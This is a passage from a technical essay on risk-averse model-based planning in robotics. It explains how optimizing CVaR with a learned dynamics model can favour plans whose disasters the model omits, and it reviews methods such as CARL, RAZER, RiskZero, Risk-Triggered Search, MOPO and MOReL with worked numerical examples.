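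Making the planner more cautious does not help. Plan B's modelled CVaR is 10 − 2.2/α, so it falls from −12 to −34 when α drops from 0.1 to 0.05, while Plan C's is 12 at every α. C's lead widens because greater risk aversion increases the penalty for the disaster the model wrongly predicts for B, but adds no penalty for the danger it misses in C.

Risk aversion can even cause a disaster that a mean planner would have avoided. Consider what happens if C is replaced with a plan D that has a 2% chance of −100 and otherwise returns 7, while the model predicts 7 every time. The mean planner still chooses B, whose predicted mean is 7.8 against 7 for D, and is safe. The CVaR planner rejects B because the model wrongly predicts a possible disaster, and it prefers D to A by one point. It therefore runs a 2% risk of −100, with a true mean return of 4.86.

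### Why the search finds omitted disasters

The example relies on the model being wrong about particular plans, and a search tends to find such plans even if the model's errors average out. Suppose every available risky plan is really like C, with a 2% chance of −100. The model estimates this chance at either 0% or 4%, with equal probability and independently for each plan, so its estimates are right on average. The modelled CVaR is 12 for a plan with an estimate of 0% and −32.8 for one with an estimate of 4%. The average is −10.4, the real value.

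When the CVaR planner chooses between one such plan and the safe plan A, the model includes the disaster half the time, and the planner then takes A. With ten risky plans, the model omits the disaster from at least one of them with probability 1,023/1,024, and the planner takes such a plan. The plan's modelled CVaR is 12, but its true CVaR is −10.4. The mean planner takes a risky plan in every case, since even a plan modelled with a 4% chance of disaster has a modelled mean of 7.52. So with ten risky plans the CVaR planner takes the 2% risk almost as often as the mean planner, compared with half as often when there is only one.

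This is the optimizer's curse again, with errors ten times as large. Omitting C's disaster adds 2.24 points to its modelled mean and 22.4 to its modelled CVaR. A mean planner would accept a loss of up to 2.24 points elsewhere, for example from a slower route, to switch from a plan whose disaster the model correctly predicts to one whose disaster it omits. A CVaR planner would accept a loss of up to 22.4. The lower the level α, the more return the planner will give up for such a plan.

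Risk aversion still works where the model predicts the disaster. If the estimates had been 1% or 3% instead of 0% or 4%, the planner would have scored every risky plan at 0.8 or below and chosen A, no matter how many plans it compared. The harm arises when the model omits a disaster, and searching more plans gives the planner more chances to find such an omission.

The best-documented cases of this effect come from finance, where CVaR is called *expected shortfall* and investors estimate it from past returns. *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall* (Kondor, 2014) describes how this estimate can mislead an optimizer choosing a portfolio. Suppose one asset has beaten another in each of ten recorded months. Moving money from the second asset to the first improves the portfolio's return in all ten months, including the worst one. If the investor may also sell borrowed shares of the second asset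 to buy more of the first, the estimated risk can fall without limit, even below zero. Kondor calls this a false arbitrage alert, since the record may be too short to contain the first asset's losses. An asset that crashes in one month out of 50 has an 82% chance of showing no crash in ten months.

A longer record makes these alerts rarer, but no finite record rules them out. For large portfolios, Kondor reports a sharp threshold. If the risk measure is the single worst recorded outcome, the optimization breaks down once the number of assets exceeds half the number of observations, so 100 assets need more than 200 observations. Minimizing variance for the same 100 assets needs only more than 100. *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* (2008) finds expected shortfall, also called CVaR, more sensitive to noise than variance at every level α. *Optimal Liquidation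 Strategies Regularize Portfolio Selection* (2010) reports the same failure for all *coherent* risk measures, a family that includes CVaR and is defined by a few consistency rules. *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* (2015) concludes that "nobody should be using Expected Shortfall for the purpose of portfolio optimization".

That verdict does not carry over directly to robots. A planner cannot scale up an action without limit as an investor can scale up a position, so omitting a disaster raises its score by only a finite amount. A learned dynamics model also interpolates between the recorded cases, whereas a record of past returns gives zero probability to anything it does not contain. The finance results do support the idea that optimizing a tail estimate favours options whose losses are missing from the data. Kondor defends expected shortfall as a measure of a given portfolio's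 risk, but objects to optimizing it without a *regularizer*, a term or constraint that keeps the solution away from extreme positions.

### CVaR as protection against a wrong model

There is a good argument on the other side, according to which a CVaR planner should cope with model errors better than a mean planner. It starts from a second definition of CVaR, as the lowest average an opponent could produce by reweighting the outcomes:

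$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_{\xi}\; \mathbb{E}[\xi Z] \quad\text{with}\quad 0 \le \xi \le \frac{1}{\alpha},\;\; \mathbb{E}[\xi]=1$$

The opponent multiplies the probability of each outcome by a weight ξ, which can be at most 5 at level 0.2. On the bridge, where one simulated crossing in ten ends in a fall, a weight of 5 raises the probability of a fall to 50%. The average becomes 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 90 = −5, which is the CVaR computed earlier from the two worst crossings.

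Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extend this to the transitions of a dynamics model. They imagine an adversary who multiplies the probability of each transition by a factor $m_t$, under the constraint that along every trajectory

$$m_1(s_1\mid s_0)\; m_2(s_2\mid s_1)\cdots m_T(s_T\mid s_{T-1}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

They prove that the worst expected cost the adversary can cause equals the CVaR of the total cost at level α. The proof is short. The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities, so the adversary's changes multiply it by the product of the factors. The changed probabilities still add up to one, which means that these products average one, and the constraint keeps them at or below 1/α. Those are the conditions on ξ. (For the two to match exactly, the factors must be free to depend on the whole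 history, although the paper writes them as functions of the last two states. Whether a run belongs to the worst tenth depends on the cost it has already built up.)

Chow and colleagues' result connects two approaches that Rigter treats as alternatives. *Robust* planning maximizes the expected return under the worst model in a plausible set, without considering how likely each model is. *Risk-sensitive* planning uses one model and accounts for the spread of its outcomes. According to the result, a planner that maximizes CVaR in one model also plans robustly over all the models that the adversary's budget allows.

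If no trajectory is more than 1/α times as likely in reality as the model predicts, the modelled CVaR at level α is a lower bound on the plan's real *mean* return. It is not a lower bound on the real CVaR, because model error can use up the whole reweighting and leave none for bad luck in the environment. To cover both, the designer multiplies the level needed for model error by the level wanted for the real CVaR. For example, if the model understates the probability of some trajectories by up to a factor of 2, a designer who wants a lower bound on the real CVaR at level 0.1 must compute the modelled CVaR at level 0.05.

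Chow and colleagues also tested planning with a wrong model. A simulated vehicle crossed a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles, and 5% of its moves went in a random direction. Using the original map, they computed one policy to minimise mean cost and another to minimise CVaR at level 0.11. They then tested both in 400 runs on altered maps, where each obstacle had a 50% chance of having moved to a neighbouring cell. The mean policy failed in more than 120 runs and the CVaR policy in 5. On successful runs, the CVaR policy's average cost was only slightly higher, at 18.9 against 18.1 for the mean policy.

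The result is strong evidence that tail weighting can help with some model errors, but the theorem does not explain it. On the original map, a collision in a free cell has probability zero, so no reweighting would reveal that an obstacle had moved there. More likely, the random moves made the CVaR policy stay well clear of the obstacles on the map, and that margin was also wide enough for obstacles that had shifted by one cell. The policy would keep no such margin around an obstacle missing from the map.

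### Outcomes the model gives no probability

The adversary can only multiply probabilities, so an outcome with zero probability in the model keeps zero probability. Plan C's modelled CVaR stays at 12 at every level because the model contains no disaster to reweight. This remains true as α approaches zero, where Chow and colleagues show that their planning equation considers the worst next state among those with positive probability in the model. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, study this extreme case, in which the agent maximizes the lowest return that can occur. A planner that relies on a learned model maximizes the lowest return possible under that model.

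If the model gave plan C a 0.1% chance of −100 instead of none, it would still understate the real chance by a factor of 20, but a lower CVaR level could in principle correct the error. CVaR at level 0.05 multiplies the modelled chance by 20 and gives 9.76, exactly the real mean. To recover the real CVaR at level 0.1, which is −10.4, the designer would have to use level 0.005. At the original level of 0.1, the plan would still score 10.88 and win.

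Many dynamics models predict a Gaussian distribution, which gives every outcome some probability, but in practice often too little for extra weight to matter. If the model predicts the robot's sideways position with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and the edge is 10 centimetres from the mean, the chance of going over in that step is about 1 in 10²³. Even multiplied by a billion, that chance is negligible.

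A different kind of robust planning can add outcomes. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control with Total Variation Distance* (2022) considers every distribution within a chosen total variation distance of the model, including those that put probability where the model has none. In terms of returns, with the distance set to δ, the worst expected return is

$$\delta\, z_{\min} + (1-\delta)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\delta}(\hat Z)$$

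With δ at 0.02 and a worst return of −100, plan C scores 0.02 × (−100) + 0.98 × 12 = 9.76, again the real mean. But the designer must supply both δ and the list of possible outcomes, since neither comes from the model. The formula also makes the same allowance for error in every plan. Plan A scores 3.88 and plan B 5.6, so the planner still picks C. Pariente and Indelman's limit also ranks C first, giving exactly −10.4 for C, −15.2 for A and −34 for B. A uniform allowance for error corrects the planner's expectations but doesn't change its choice. To do that, the allowance would have to be larger for plans where the model has less data.

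### One risk budget or a new one at every step

In Chow and colleagues' constraint, the factors along a whole trajectory share one budget of 1/α. This is static CVaR. Dynamic CVaR, which Du and colleagues call *iterated* CVaR, replaces the average over next states with a CVaR at every step:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V(s')\big], \qquad s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the score of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V(s')$ is the score of continuing from the next state. The adversary can now multiply probabilities by up to 1/α at each step, so it can multiply the probability of a $k$-step path by up to $(1/\alpha)^k$. At α = 0.1, a path with three unlikely steps in a row can be weighted at 1,000 times its probability.

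The difference can determine the ravine robot's route. Suppose the robot falls off the bridge only if it slips on three consecutive steps, and the model gives each of the 100 steps a 2% chance of a slip. The chance of a fall is then about 0.08%.

| Objective at α = 0.1 | Effective chance of a fall | Score of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.08% | 89.9 |
| Static CVaR | 0.8% | 88.5 |
| Dynamic CVaR | 47% | about 0 |

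Static CVaR multiplies the chance of a fall by 10, while dynamic CVaR multiplies the chance of each slip by 10, to 20%. At that rate, almost half of all crossings include a run of three slips. The path scores 60, so the dynamic planner avoids the bridge and the other two planners use it.

Now suppose the model is wrong and the real chance of a slip is 0.2%. With that figure, dynamic CVaR would have given the bridge a score of 89.9. An error of 1.8 percentage points in a one-step prediction has therefore lowered the bridge's score by about 90 points under dynamic CVaR and 1.5 under static CVaR. Dynamic CVaR is far more prone to react to a fictitious disaster when the model slightly overestimates the probability of each of several steps leading to it.

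The two objectives give similar results when a single unlucky step is enough to cause the disaster. If one slip causes a fall and the model gives it a 0.02% chance per step, the total chance is 2%. Static CVaR raises this to 20% and dynamic CVaR to 18%. Neither objective protects against a disaster the model omits, because a path that includes a step with zero probability has zero probability however the other steps are weighted.

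Researchers disagree on whether iterated or static risk is preferable. Chow and colleagues call iterated risk very conservative. Du and colleagues want that caution where a catastrophic state is unacceptable, as with an unmanned helicopter that may suffer a sensor or control failure at any moment and must not crash onto the workers below. They consider static CVaR suitable for fields such as finance, where a bad outcome costs more but is not fatal.

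Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, choose dynamic risk for their algorithm 1R2R because it is easier to optimise. Static risk is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that an action that looks less risky at one moment may not at another. A decomposition that Chow and colleagues use shows why. After each step, the planner evaluates the rest of the attempt at a new level, equal to the old level times the weight on the step that occurred. If the level starts at α = 0.1 and a calm step carries a weight of 0.5, the new level is 0.05, and the planner becomes more cautious. If a modelled gust carries the full weight of 10 instead, the new level is 1. The planner then judges the rest of the crossing by its plain mean, which leaves it no protection against errors in the model's predictions for the remaining steps.

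Dynamic CVaR also takes a lot of data to learn. In *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2023) study *regret*, the total return an agent loses compared with the best policy while it learns. They construct a hard case in which every algorithm's regret grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\alpha^{-(H-1)}}$ for attempts of $H$ steps. At α = 0.1, ten more steps multiply that factor by 100,000. In a separate paper, Du and colleagues find a milder limit for environments in which no reachable state is very hard to reach. In both papers, learning is difficult because the agent seldom visits the states that dominate the score, so it has to collect more data there. An offline agent cannot collect more data, so its score depends on what the model predicts for those states.

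## Planners that score actions by their worst simulated outcomes

Changing how a decision-time planner scores a plan's simulated outcomes is enough to make it risk-averse. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, steered a simulated car with PETS, the sampling planner described earlier. In each search round, the planner drew 400 candidate sequences of 25 actions, simulated them with an ensemble of five networks, and based the next round on the 40 best.

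To simulate a candidate, the planner assigns each particle to one of the networks, rolls the particles forward, and combines their returns into one score. The original PETS averages the returns of all 20 particles, whereas a CVaR planner at level 0.1 would average only the two worst. Since the search keeps candidates by their score, the risk measure also affects which candidates it tries next.

A tail score depends heavily on how the planner assigns particles to networks. A particle can keep one network for the whole rollout or switch to a random one at every step. Suppose four of the five networks predict that the ravine robot goes straight along the bridge, while the fifth predicts a sideways drift of 0.15 centimetres per step. The edge is 10 centimetres away. After 100 steps, the particles that kept the fifth network have drifted 15 centimetres and fallen, so the CVaR at level 0.2 is −100.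 Particles that switch use the fifth network about 20 times, drift about 3 centimetres and stay on the bridge, so the CVaR is 90. If the fifth network is right, switching has hidden a real danger, but switching can also exaggerate danger. If the fifth network instead predicts a 10% chance of slipping off at every step, 20% of the particles fall when each keeps its network, and 87% fall when they switch.

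Even with a perfect model, the score can miss rare failures if the planner simulates too few particles. If a plan has a 2% chance of a fall, 20 simulated particles will all cross safely about two times in three. Among 400 candidates with this risk, about 267 show no fall, and the planner picks one of those. Simulating more particles reduces this error, though it doesn't reduce errors in the model. With 228 particles per plan, the chance of missing the fall drops below 1%, but about four of the 400 candidates would still look safe.

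Fixed action sequences, by contrast, make the planner overestimate risk. When a simulated gust pushes a particle sideways, the particle keeps following the planned commands, whereas the real robot would measure its new position and steer back. Replanning would therefore prevent some of the falls in the worst tenth of simulated outcomes.

### CARL: practise first, then be careful

Zhang and colleagues designed CARL to let a robot learn about danger where failure does little harm, then act cautiously where failure is serious. In *pretraining*, PETS trains one ensemble on many practice environments that differ in a property the planner cannot observe, such as the width of the car. Crashes there usually do not end the attempt. In *adaptation*, the planner faces a new environment, often outside the range of the practice ones, where a crash does end the attempt. The planner switches to a cautious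 score and keeps training the networks on the new data.

CARL has two versions of the cautious score. One keeps only the worst particles:

$$R_\gamma(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\; r^i \le v_{100-\gamma}} r^i$$

Here $r^i$ is the return of particle $i$ under action sequence $A$, $N$ is the number of particles, $v_{100-\gamma}$ is the return at the $(100-\gamma)$th percentile, and γ sets the level of caution (it is not the discount factor). Zhang and colleagues set γ to 50, so the score adds up the worst half of the returns. Dividing by $N$ instead of $N/2$ halves every plan's score but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the planner maximizes CVaR at level 0.5. This is mild risk aversion, since by the 1/α rule it only doubles the possible effect of a model error.

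The other version keeps the mean return $R(A)$ and subtracts a penalty for predicted catastrophes:

$$R_\lambda(A) = R(A) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{H} \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E} \big[\,c_j(s_{i-1},a_{i-1}) > \beta\,\big]$$

$E$ is the number of networks, $c_j$ is the probability of a catastrophe that network $j$ predicts, and the square bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. To train $c_j$, the designers must label the catastrophic states in the practice data, for example those where the car touches the edge of the road. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.5 and λ to 10,000 times the number of networks. A plan therefore loses 10,000 points if even one network predicts a catastrophe probability above 0.5 at one step, while a good run on the half-cheetah task earns about 1,400. In effect, any single network can rule out a plan. But if all five networks predict a 40% chance, the plan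 loses nothing.

The baseline for both versions was the same planner, except that it scored actions by their mean simulated outcome. In the half-cheetah test, the simulated runner had to run with a disabled front foot after practising with other joints disabled. A catastrophe was defined as its head touching the floor. In the ball-handling test, a robotic hand with 24 joints rotated two balls in its palm. The test used six ball sizes, most of them outside the range used in practice.

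| Score | Half-cheetah reward | Ball handling |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | near 1,200 | the comparison case |
| Worst half of returns | 750 | more drops at every ball size |
| Mean minus catastrophe penalty | about 1,400 | fewer drops at every ball size |

The half-cheetah figures are the best reward in ten attempts, averaged over ten runs. A planner that fails nine times and succeeds once looks good on this measure, so the separate counts of catastrophes matter more for safety. The catastrophe penalty also led to the fewest catastrophes on half-cheetah.

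The worst-half score helped on one task, balancing a pole more than three times as long as any used for practice. Both cautious planners kept the pole up longer than the others, although nearly every attempt still ended in a catastrophe. When the car was twice as wide as the widest practice car, only the planner with the catastrophe penalty got round the corner.

The penalty could also make things worse. With β at 0.25, a network's prediction of a 25% chance of catastrophe was enough to rule out a plan, and the car often did not turn at all. Sometimes it then hit other road edges that it had never encountered in training. As with plan D in the earlier example, the planner avoided a predicted disaster and ran into one that the model omitted.

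The study does not isolate model error as the cause of the 750 result. The worst half of a runner's returns may consist largely of slow runs, so the worst-half score can favour timid movement even with perfect predictions. The catastrophe penalty also used labels that the worst-half score lacked. Zhang and colleagues' own explanation is that aversion to low reward was not enough to keep the head off the floor. Model error is a more plausible cause in ball handling, where they used an ensemble of three deterministic networks. All the spread in the simulated returns there came from disagreement among the networks, so the worst half contained no real randomness. Running the same planner on the true simulator instead of the networks would settle whether model error caused the runner's result, since reaching only 750 again would rule it out.

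### RAZER: one sign for noise, the other for ignorance

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, did use true simulators for half of their tests. Their planner, RAZER, which they first presented in 2021, keeps the mean and adds three terms. In costs, where lower is better, a plan scores

$$\text{mean cost} \;+\; w_A\sum_{t}\sqrt{V^A_t} \;-\; w_E\sum_{t}\sqrt{V^E_t} \;+\; w_S\sum_{t}\big[\,p_t > \delta\,\big]$$

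$V^A_t$ measures aleatoric uncertainty by averaging the variance that the networks predict for the particles at step $t$. $V^E_t$ measures epistemic uncertainty by the spread of the networks' outputs along an extra rollout that follows mean predictions instead of random draws. The planner's objective penalizes aleatoric uncertainty and rewards epistemic uncertainty. The last term adds a large penalty for every step at which $p_t$, the predicted probability of entering a forbidden region, exceeds a tolerance δ.

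The noise penalty avoids the problem of too few particles. If the network predicts strong gusts, the planner penalizes crossing the bridge even when no sampled particle falls. However, the penalty also counts harmless variation, such as gusts that push the robot along the bridge.

To compute $p_t$ quickly, RAZER fits a Gaussian to the particles at each step. This can greatly underestimate the probability of a rare accident. Suppose 95% of the particles stay at the centre of the bridge and 5% land 12 centimetres to the side, past the edge, which is 10 centimetres from the centre. The fitted Gaussian has a mean of 0.6 centimetres and a standard deviation of 2.6 centimetres, which puts the chance of being past the edge at about 0.016%. With a tolerance of 1%, the planner would accept the plan even though 5% of the particles fell.

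Vlastelica and colleagues tested planners on a task where an agent must reach a platform by one of three bridges over lava. The longest bridge has walls, a shorter one has none, and the shortest has random side winds. With a model trained on data from the whole map, a planner that scored actions by their average outcome reached the platform in 58% of 50 runs, because it sometimes tried the windy bridge. RAZER, which penalizes noise, reached it in up to 96% of runs, depending on the weight of the penalty. With very large weights, the agent moved very slowly and earned less reward.

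The second test with a learned model used a half-cheetah whose commands became noisy above a certain speed. With the noise penalty, it earned higher returns sooner and rarely broke a limit on body height that the mean planner often broke. The other two tests used noisy copies of the true simulator. A robot arm learned to slide a box across the table and lift it only where its grip was steady, and it dropped the box in under 20% of runs even with considerable noise. A four-legged robot leaned towards a target and almost always stayed clear of a fragile object.

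These results support risk-averse scoring when the planner models the noise accurately. In the bridge test, the model's training data covered all three bridges, and the last two tests had no model error to exploit. None of the four tests measures the effect of the noise penalty in regions without data, where a network's predicted variance is arbitrary.

### Should a safety planner seek out what it doesn't know?

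Vlastelica and colleagues add an epistemic bonus to a planner meant to avoid danger because a model with too little data may lead the agent to avoid safe places as well as enter unsafe ones. On the three bridges, the mean planner found one route, kept using it and stopped learning about the rest of the map, while the planner with the bonus went on to explore the other bridges. Separating the two uncertainties was essential because an agent that sought out all unpredictability would have stayed at the windy bridge, where no amount of data makes the wind predictable.

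The case against the bonus depends on how bad a failure is. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the ravine bridge always collapses and an 80% chance that it never does. The robot has ten trips to make, and a fall ends them all. Keeping to the path earns 600. Trying the bridge and continuing to use it if it holds earns 900 with probability 0.8 and −100 otherwise, an average of 700. A planner that maximizes the mean should try the bridge. A CVaR planner at level 0.2 compares −100 with 600, so it should never try. The bonus is therefore a sensible way to collect data, but it contradicts the objective of a planner that really is averse to the worst case, unless someone first makes the failure harmless, for example by putting the robot on a safety line.

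CARL explores in practice environments and acts cautiously in the real one, which works to the extent that the practice environments resemble the real one. I expect most designers would want the same division with RAZER, with the bonus on while collecting data and off, or reversed into a penalty, at deployment. The bonus rewards disagreement among the networks, so it sends the agent to check dangers that some networks predict and others don't. But if all the networks wrongly agree that a stretch of the bridge is safe, the bonus there is zero.

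### Tree search with whole distributions

PETS and its descendants score fixed sequences of actions. *Monte-Carlo tree search*, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulated run follows actions that have scored well so far, extends the tree at the bottom, and uses the result to update the scores of the actions it took. The tree can hold a different next action for each outcome, so a plan can include steering back after a gust. The standard version stores only the average return for each action, which doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes are.

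*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents two algorithms that store a distribution of returns for each action. CATSO stores it as probabilities on a grid of values, and PATSO as weighted particles. To choose an action, both draw a random distribution close to the stored one, compute its CVaR, and add a bonus for actions they have seldom tried. They apply CVaR again at every level of the tree, so the search objective is dynamic CVaR, although the experiments evaluate the resulting plans by static CVaR. Rounding returns to a grid with spacing Δ adds an error proportional to Δ/α, so the factor 1/α appears here too.

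The five test tasks each offer a safe option and a risky one that does better on average. The table gives the number of catastrophes in 200 test runs, averaged over 50 repetitions.

| Task | Standard tree search | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky treasure | 119.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut past a cliff | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarded maze | 61.7 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Betting game | 21.1 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Road network | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0 |

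CATSO did no better than standard search on the road network, and PATSO did worse than CATSO at betting, so neither is reliably the safer of the two. Risk aversion also lowered the average reward in the treasure task, where both planners chose a certain 2 over a gamble that yields 500 with probability 0.4 and loses 10 otherwise, an average of 194.

Trinh and colleagues' search draws its next states from the task's true transition probabilities rather than a learned model, and separate test runs in the same task confirm the tail estimates. Their results therefore show how well the search handles risk when the model is exact. They leave learned dynamics to future work and expect model error to interact with both the stored distributions and the CVaR calculation.

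### RiskZero: tree search in a learned model

*RiskZero* (2026) takes that step. It builds on MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by tree search in a model it had learned without being given the rules. MuZero's model predicts only what the search needs, mainly rewards and expected future return, rather than the next board or image.

A model that preserves only average rewards can mislead a risk-averse planner. Trinh and colleagues give the example of one action that always gives a reward of 5 and another that gives 10 or 0 with equal probability. A model that replaced the second action's random reward with a certain 5 would be sufficient for planning by the mean, but it would omit the possibility of getting 0. Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove more generally that a model can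 be accurate enough for optimal planning by the mean but not for optimal planning under risk.

RiskZero's networks therefore predict distributions of rewards and of future returns. The search adds up samples of the return so far, the rewards along the branch and the return still to come, then sorts the totals and gives the worst ones more weight. But the network that predicts the next state is still deterministic, so each action leads to only one next state. The search can detect that a crossing is risky, but it can't plan one reaction to a gust and another to calm air. Voelcker et al. (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found that deterministic models can be enough to learn accurate values in agents of this type, but that calibrated stochastic models still have an advantage.

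Of the planners here, RiskZero comes closest to directly checking whether a learned tail is accurate. It reports that it recovers the correct quantiles of the return distribution and beats earlier risk-sensitive methods on all its tasks. In those tasks, the agent can fail as often as it needs to. The proof that RiskZero converges to the best risk-sensitive policy similarly assumes that every possible history has a positive probability of occurring during training. Under that assumption the agent also experiences every possible disaster, which a robot learning from a fixed dataset cannot do.

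### Risk-Triggered Search: a threshold in place of a tail

*Risk-Triggered Search* (Deng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model that predicts a compact code for future camera images, and leaves that model unchanged. A separate policy proposes a plan, and the model rolls it forward. A small added network, the *risk head*, then estimates for each block of five actions whether the plan will break a safety rule, such as by driving into a wall. The method relies on these estimates instead of averaging the worst simulated outcomes. If the estimate for every block is below a threshold, the robot executes the plan. Otherwise, a cross-entropy search uses 385 evaluations to look for the plan closest to the original that passes the same threshold.

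Predicting a plan's outcome with the model helps the risk head recognize dangerous plans. One test measured how often the head rated a dangerous plan as riskier than a safe one starting from the same image. Given only the current state, it did so 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Adding the planned actions raised this to 55% on a navigation task and 53% on a two-joint arm, and adding the model's predicted future raised it to 79% on both. Deng and colleagues trained the risk head on predicted futures, not on encodings of real ones, so that it could adapt to the model's drift. But the labels came from a simulator, where breaking a rule does no real harm.

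Choosing the closest safe plan can make the robot stall. If a plan heads into a wall at speed $v$, stopping changes it by $v^2$ in squared distance, while turning to move along the wall at speed $w$ changes it by $v^2 + w^2$, so the search selects stopping. Deng and colleagues add a term $(w-v)^2$ for lost speed. The total is then $2v^2$ for stopping and $1.5v^2$ for moving along the wall at half speed. In mazes the model had never seen, the added term cut needless stops from 2.1 to 0.7 per attempt and raised the share of safe arrivals from 72.1% to 75.8%, though violations also rose, from 7.6% to 9.1%.

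Deng and colleagues checked the executed paths for violations in the simulator, independently of the risk head. The share of attempts with violations fell from 21.5% under the original policy to 2.3% on the navigation task, from 50% to 8.6% in the mazes, and from 84.5% to 37.8% with the arm. On an object-pushing task, it fell only from 16.5% to 15.4%.

The arm's result is the most informative. In a separate test on candidate plans, the risk head caught 94.9% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged only 2.5% of the safe ones, yet more than a third of the executed attempts still broke a rule. Part of the gap may come from repetition, since ten independent decisions with a 5% chance of a miss at each would include at least one miss 40% of the time. Part may come from moments when no candidate passes the threshold and the planner has to fall back on a default. The search may also contribute,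 because it looks for the passing plan closest to one already judged dangerous, and the dangerous plans that the risk head misses fit that description well. A detection rate measured on a fixed set of plans is a poor guide to how well the detector will work on plans that a search chooses against it.

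## Training policies on pessimistic simulated experience

A policy trained by background planning does not search while the robot moves, so any risk aversion has to come from the simulated experience it was trained on. The training loop is usually that of model-based policy optimization (MBPO), run on a fixed dataset. Pessimistic methods make the simulated data worse than the model predicts wherever the model seems unreliable. Most do this to stop the policy from exploiting model errors, not to protect it against unlucky random outcomes, and a method can succeed at one and fail at the other.

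### Three ways to make simulated data pessimistic

MOPO (Model-based Offline Policy Optimization), which Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020, lowers the reward. Each simulated step earns

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u(s,a)$ estimates how unreliable the model is for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

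MOReL, from Rahul Kidambi and colleagues in the same year, ends the rollout instead. It treats a state-action pair as unknown if the ensemble's predictions for it differ by more than a threshold. An unknown pair leads to an *absorbing state*, which the simulated robot can never leave and which carries a large negative reward.

RAMBO, which Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes published in 2022, trains the policy to raise its return while training the model to shift its predictions towards states where the policy does badly. The model must still fit the recorded data, so its predictions can shift most where data are scarce. Their later method, 1R2R, shifts the sampled transitions without changing the model.

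Lowering the reward and ending the rollout can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the model predicts a safe crossing of the ravine bridge, worth 90, and $u$ is the share of probability that the model may have assigned to the wrong outcomes at a step. A fall scores −100, which is 190 less than a safe crossing, so the penalty weight λ is 190. MOReL ends the rollout when $u$ exceeds its threshold of 0.01, and it gives the halted attempt the same score as a fall.

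| Where the model is unreliable | Bridge under MOPO | Bridge under MOReL |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly, at all 100 steps ($u$ = 0.002) | 52 | 90 |
| Badly, at one step ($u$ = 0.05) | 80.5 | −100 |

The path scores 60. MOPO therefore avoids the bridge when small uncertainties add up over the crossing, but takes it when a single step is highly uncertain. MOReL takes the bridge in the first case and avoids it in the second.

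### The lower-bound argument

The argument for MOPO's penalty is a proof that, under one assumption, a policy's penalized return in the model is never higher than its real return. Let $V(s)$ be the real expected return from continuing with policy π from state $s$, let $B$ be the difference between its highest and lowest values, and treat the reward as known. The proof compares the model with the real environment one step at a time:

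1. Imagine an attempt that runs in the model for the first $t$ steps and in the real environment after that. With $t = 0$ it earns the real return, and as $t$ grows it approaches the modelled return.
2. Moving the switch one step later replaces one real transition with a modelled one. The expected return then changes by the difference in $V$ between the two predictions of the next state, which is at most $B$ times the total variation distance between them, discounted.
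3. Adding up these changes over all $t$ limits the gap between the modelled and the real return.

Now assume that $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the total variation distance for every state and action, and set $\lambda = \gamma B$. Then

$$J_T(\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat T}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, u(s_t,a_t)\big)\right]$$

The right-hand side averages over states that the policy visits *in the model*, so the designer can compute it without touching the real environment. The gap is equally limited in the other direction, which gives a guarantee for $\hat\pi$, the policy with the highest penalized return. For every other policy π,

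$$J_T(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_T(\pi) - 2\lambda\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\hat T}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

If the model is exact on the wide path, $u$ is zero there, and the policy that training selects must average at least 60 in the real environment, whether or not it uses the bridge.

The weak point is the assumption that $u$ is at least as large as the model's true error, even for states and actions that appear nowhere in the data. MOPO's implementation sets $u$ to the largest spread that any network in the ensemble predicts, and no theorem guarantees that this exceeds the true error. If all the networks confidently predict a safe crossing over a slippery stretch, $u$ is close to zero and the supposed lower bound can be far above the real return.

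The proof also concerns the mean. To bound CVaR at level α in the same way, the penalty has to grow by 1/α, because the same model error can shift CVaR by that much more. In the earlier example with three plans, the model was right about plan A, predicted a fictitious disaster for plan B and missed a real one in plan C. If $u$ reports the true errors, which are 0 for A and 0.02 for B and C, the scores at α = 0.1 are:

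| Plan | Real mean | Penalized mean | Real CVaR | Penalized CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 10 | 5.6 | 10 | −34 |
| C | 9.76 | 9.76 | −10.4 | −10.4 |

A policy trained on the penalized mean still chooses C, with its 2% chance of −100, and the guarantee holds because C's real mean is good. A policy trained on the penalized CVaR chooses A, which would not happen with a uniform allowance for error. It also rejects B, the best plan, because $u$ measures the size of an error but not its direction. The penalty is therefore as large when the model predicts a disaster that would not happen as when it fails to predict one that would.

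### 1R2R: sampling bad luck

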